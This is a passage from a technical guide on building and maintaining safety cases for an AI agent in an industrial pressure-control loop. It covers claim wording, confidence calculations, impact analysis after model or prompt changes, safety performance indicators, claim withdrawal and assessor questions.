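A trained checker can still help if a conventional function backs it up. If a second model caught 80% of the set-point agent's dangerous errors, the reactor would have 0.1 excursions a year instead of 0.5, and the trip would need a PFD of 0.01 instead of 0.002. Supporting the lower rate at 95% confidence would take 30 reactor-years without an excursion.

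## Writing the claim and keeping it valid after changes

A claim in a safety case should be no wider than the test evidence for it. Suppose the pressure agent works in the ordinary control system of a vessel that has its own conventional trip, and the agent has no part in any trip. The owner wants credit for a tenfold risk reduction, the most that IEC 61511 allows such a control system. The developer has 500 clean runs and must state what claim they support.

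### Wording the claim

A complete claim names the hazard, the failure, the version, the operational profile, the bound, the confidence level and the assumptions.

| Part of the claim | Pressure agent |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Overpressure in vessel 12 from causes other than the agent |
| Failure | No close command within ten seconds of the pressure passing the limit |
| Version | Agent 4.1, with its recorded model, prompt, tools and settings |
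| Operational profile | The five kinds of excursion in the test plan, in the plan's proportions |
| Bound | Failure on at most 0.6% of excursions |
| Confidence | 95%, from 500 independent runs without a failure |
| Assumptions | The agent starts each excursion afresh, and the simulator behaves like the plant |

People tend to drop the assumptions first when they quote such a claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a notation that prevents this by keeping assumptions attached to claims. A claim G that depends on an assumption A is written "G given A", and every claim further up the argument carries the same condition. Analysts can remove the condition only by estimating how likely A is to hold and how credible G would be without A.

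The following statements show what goes wrong when parts are missing.

| Faulty statement | Corrected statement |
|---|---|
| "The agent is SIL 2." | "The agent has no SIL. The vessel's separate trip has to meet SIL 2." |
| "The agent made no dangerous error in 500 runs, so it is 99.4% reliable." | "No dangerous error in 500 runs bounds the failure probability at 0.6% per excursion, at 95% confidence, for this profile and version." |
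| "The detector meets ASIL C, with one false braking in a million kilometres." | "The safety goal has ASIL C. The false-braking rate is evidence for the SOTIF acceptance criterion." |
| "Version 4.2 only rewords the prompt, so the claim still holds." | "The claim covers version 4.1. Version 4.2 has to pass its own tests first." |

### From the top claim to the test result

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, such as a test log, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. A short case for the agent could look like this:

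- The agent's shut-off fails on at most 1 in 10 excursions that the agent did not cause.
  - The sensor, computer and valve fail on at most 2% of excursions. (Evidence: hardware calculation and regular testing.)
  - The agent fails on at most 0.74% of excursions of the tested kinds.
    - The agent failed in none of 500 independent runs.
      - The checker recorded no failure in 500 runs. (Evidence: test log.)
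      - The checker recognises the failures that matter. (Evidence: it found the failures that engineers had planted.)
  - At most 6% of real excursions are of an untested kind. (Evidence: all 60 excursions logged at twelve similar vessels in ten years match a tested kind.)
  - The agent's instructions and tools fit the hazard. (Evidence: independent review against the hazard analysis.)
  - Nobody can change the agent unnoticed. (Evidence: locked configuration and change log.)

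The case contains two statistical results, so each needs 97.5% confidence for the pair to reach 95%. This raises the agent's bound from 0.6% to 0.74%. In the worst case, the agent fails on every excursion of an untested kind, and the total is 0.02 + 0.0074 + 0.06, or about 0.087, below the permitted 0.1.

Most of that total comes from the plant's records. Ten times as many test runs would lower the total only from 0.087 to 0.080. A checker that missed half of all failures would raise it only to 0.094. The developer should therefore look for more logged excursions before running more tests.

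The last two claims add nothing to the sum, but the safety case needs them because the 500 runs can't show that the pressure limit in the agent's instructions is right or that the agent hasn't changed since those runs.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only remove a reason to believe it. "The agent misreads sensors that report in psi" would rebut the claim about tested excursions if the tests were supposed to cover such sensors. "The team chose the five kinds of excursion after reading the same 60 logs" undercuts the 6% figure, because the logs would then match those kinds by construction. The developer could answer this doubt by showing that the team chose the five kinds before anyone opened the logs. Otherwise, the developer needs fresh logs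 to support the claim.

The case should record each defeater and its answer so that later engineers can see which doubts the developer considered. Some doubts will remain. An assessor may accept a few minor ones but has to consider their combined effect. For example, an assessor may tolerate ten unexplained warnings from an analysis tool but not a hundred.

### How much confidence the whole argument deserves

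The 0.74% is a probability within the argument. An assessor may also want to know how likely the argument itself is to be right. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe how to estimate this within Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging safety cases. Assessors look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and check that every claim follows from the claims below it. They put numbers on their confidence only after the argument passes both checks. The logic has to be sound at every SIL and ASIL. At lower levels, developers may save money by accepting weaker evidence or less rigour, and the numbers can help them decide where to do so.

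The calculation starts from the evidence and works upwards. The rule for combining subclaims depends on how they are related. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three subclaims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
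| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 90% by the conditional confidences (89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each removes the same doubts as the others | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Similar inputs therefore give anything from 55% to 99.7%, and an assessor should question the choice of rule before the numbers.

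Multiplying doubts gives the highest combined confidence and needs the most care. In another example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. With only 90% confidence that they are diverse and independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, but favourable evidence can't make the claim less credible. If testing alone justifies the 95%, the assessor should keep that figure.

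Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, are much more sceptical. They examined twelve earlier techniques and found counterexamples for nine. One technique averages over hazards, so when the evidence for one of 21 hazards was bad, the calculated support for the top claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. When they then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, the support dropped to 0.079, although the system and the evidence about its behaviour had not changed. With another technique, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%.

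They also found little evidence that the techniques work in practice. Researchers had tested only one of the twelve in an experiment, with 31 master's students. Few of the proposals explain how to use the result, so a decision-maker usually can't tell whether 80% is enough to put a system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject these arguments before any calculation, because no assessor could accept the badly supported claim as true. This deals with the obvious cases but not the subtler ones. If one subclaim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the unweighted average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each with 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, but it shows why the weights should reflect the risk. If the ten parts share the original subclaim's weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

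High confidence is also hard to reach. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied two older Assurance 2.0 formulas to a fragment of a safety case about criminals using an AI model for cyberattacks. For 95% confidence in the top-level claim, each of the fragment's seven components needed about 99.3% confidence. They expect that level to be very difficult to reach wherever a component depends on judgements about the future.

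The numbers are more useful for finding weak points. Bloomfield and Rushby model a test campaign in which a faulty system has a 33% chance of passing, partly because the checker is poor. Ensuring the specification is testable before testing begins reduces this to 13%. They admit the inputs are invented, but a developer with a similar model would learn to improve the specification and the checker before adding test runs.

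A simple formula from the same report also shows what doubt about an argument costs. If *P* is the confidence that the argument is right, then

average failure probability = *P* × (failure probability if it is right) + (1 − *P*) × (failure probability if it is wrong)

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the agent's case and assumes that the agent never closes the valve if the case is wrong. The average PFD is then 0.95 × 0.087 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.13, which exceeds the permitted 0.1. For a trip with a target PFD of 0.002, the same pessimistic assumption allows less than 0.2% doubt. An assessor therefore needs an independent reason to believe that a system would still work fairly well if its safety case were wrong.

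According to slides from NCC Group (2024), the purpose of such figures is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". An evaluator gives the verdict as a written judgement of whether the system is adequately safe, based on the safety case and other relevant documents. This is the right arrangement because a person can be asked to defend a judgement.

### What lapses after a change

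A supplier may update the model without notice, so the plant's owner should have the right to refuse an update, or at least a way to detect one before the agent next acts.

Each change calls for an impact analysis, which identifies the claims that depend on whatever changed. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* includes effects on other safety functions, on connected control systems and on the risk reduction assigned to each protection layer. For the agent, the analysis might give these results:

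| Change | Evidence that lapses | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | All test runs and any review of the old model's data | All 500 runs, the disturbance tests and the data review |
| New prompt | All test runs and the review of the instructions | All 500 runs and the review |
| New tool | All test runs, and the hazard analysis where the tool can affect the valve, the sensor or the trip | The hazard analysis, then all 500 runs with the tool available |
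| New site | The 6% figure, the hardware calculation and the evidence that the simulator matches the plant | Comparison with the new site's logs, tests with its sensors and valve, and runs for any new kind of excursion |

Some evidence remains valid after a change. A new prompt does not affect the valve's failure rate or the 60 logged excursions, and the 500 runs still count at a new site if its sensors, settings and excursions match those in the tests.

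*Transfer Assurance* describes a stricter current practice, in which a retrained model would need a full assessment and a new safety case because even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects. The paper calls for methods that keep the effort in proportion to the change. For the agent, repeating all 500 simulated runs takes only about 17 hours on one copy.

The repeated runs must use newly drawn excursions. If developers adjust the prompt until the agent passes a fixed set of 500, the result shows only that the agent can handle those 500. Developers should also keep a separate set of every failure found so far, to check that old faults have not returned.

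Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". It combines change control, field indicators and a comparison that finds no statistically significant degradation. The comparison can easily miss an increase in rare failures. If the old version had no failures in 500 runs and the new one had four in 500, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level, but the upper bound on the failure probability would have tripled, from 0.006 to about 0.018. The new version should have to meet the original bound regardless of the comparison.

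Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a phased roll-out when the effects of a change are hard to predict, so several versions may operate at the same time. Each version then needs its own claim and log.

### When to withdraw the claim

A claim can also fail without any deliberate change, for example when the plant switches to a new raw material. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators to detect such failures. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a threshold, and that the claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold.

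Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as missed excursions. Leading indicators give warning before harm occurs. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, and for this agent a count of misses could fail to reveal a drop in reliability. The twelve vessels have about six excursions a year in total, so even if the agent's failure probability rose to 0.1 per excursion, there would be a 53% chance of a year without a miss.

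| Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt, tool or settings differ from the record | Any difference | Withdraw the claim at once |
| Real excursion without a close command in ten seconds | One | Withdraw the claim until engineers find the cause |
| Failures in a nightly set of 20 simulated excursions | Two in one night | Withdraw the claim and repeat the full tests |
| Real excursions of an untested kind | Two in a year | Withdraw the claim and extend the tests |
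| Close commands that take longer than eight seconds | Any increase beyond chance | Investigate |

These thresholds are illustrative, but a developer can calculate how well they work. An agent that failed on one excursion in ten would have two or more failures on about 60% of nights. If 6% of real excursions were of an untested kind, only about 5% of years would include two of them.

Withdrawing the claim means setting the agent's failure probability to 1 in the plant's risk calculation. The plant must then replace the lost tenfold risk reduction, perhaps by lowering the feed rate or posting an operator at the valve. Ratiu and colleagues list similar responses for vehicles, from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet.

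A plan to withdraw an AI function also needs evidence that it will work. Barrett and colleagues considered a claim that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. They were 48% confident that monitoring would detect a new kind of attack within a day, 81% confident that the developer would then revise the safety case within five days, and 56% confident that the system would go offline within another day. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply these figures to get 22% confidence in the whole claim. A plant can improve its chances of withdrawing a function in time by rehearsing the withdrawal and by letting the shift supervisor order it without waiting for a revised safety case.

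Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim may also be false while all its indicators stay within their thresholds. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by treating any accident that came without a warning from them as proof that the set is inadequate.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to update confidence in a claim from indicator data. Confidence should rise only when the agent correctly handles a real excursion.

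Standards are beginning to include this kind of monitoring. According to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles*, clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires continuous safety monitoring in operation. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI that repeats conformity assessment in cycles and automates evidence collection. Automation can quickly detect a changed prompt, but people still have to decide whether the tests resemble conditions in the plant.

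### What an independent assessor should ask

Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the developer's organization search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. For conventional software, a checklist from The 61508 Association (2023) gives assessors prompts for each topic, with the relevant clauses of IEC 61508 and space for supporting documents and comments. For an AI component, the assessor also needs to ask the following questions in order, because a failing answer to an early question usually makes the later ones pointless.

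| | Question | Answer that fails the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which hazard does the claim bear on? | "It shows that the agent is safe in general." |
| 2 | Does a function with a SIL or ASIL depend on the AI component? | "Yes, and the test results take the place of the standard's other requirements." |
| 3 | What counts as a dangerous failure? | "Only wrong commands", when doing nothing is also dangerous |
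| 4 | Which version did you test, and is it the one in use? | "We always use the supplier's latest model." |
| 5 | How do you know that the tests resemble real demands? | "We wrote the most realistic tests we could", with no plant or fleet records |
| 6 | When did you fix the number of runs, and which other versions did you test? | "We stopped when the result was good enough." |
| 7 | How would you find a failure that the checker missed? | "The checker has never reported a problem." |
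| 8 | What shows that the requirements, data and instructions fit the hazard? | "The test results do." |
| 9 | Who looked for defeaters, and which remain? | "The development team looked and found none." |
| 10 | What would make you withdraw the claim, and what protects people then? | "We would review it after an accident." |
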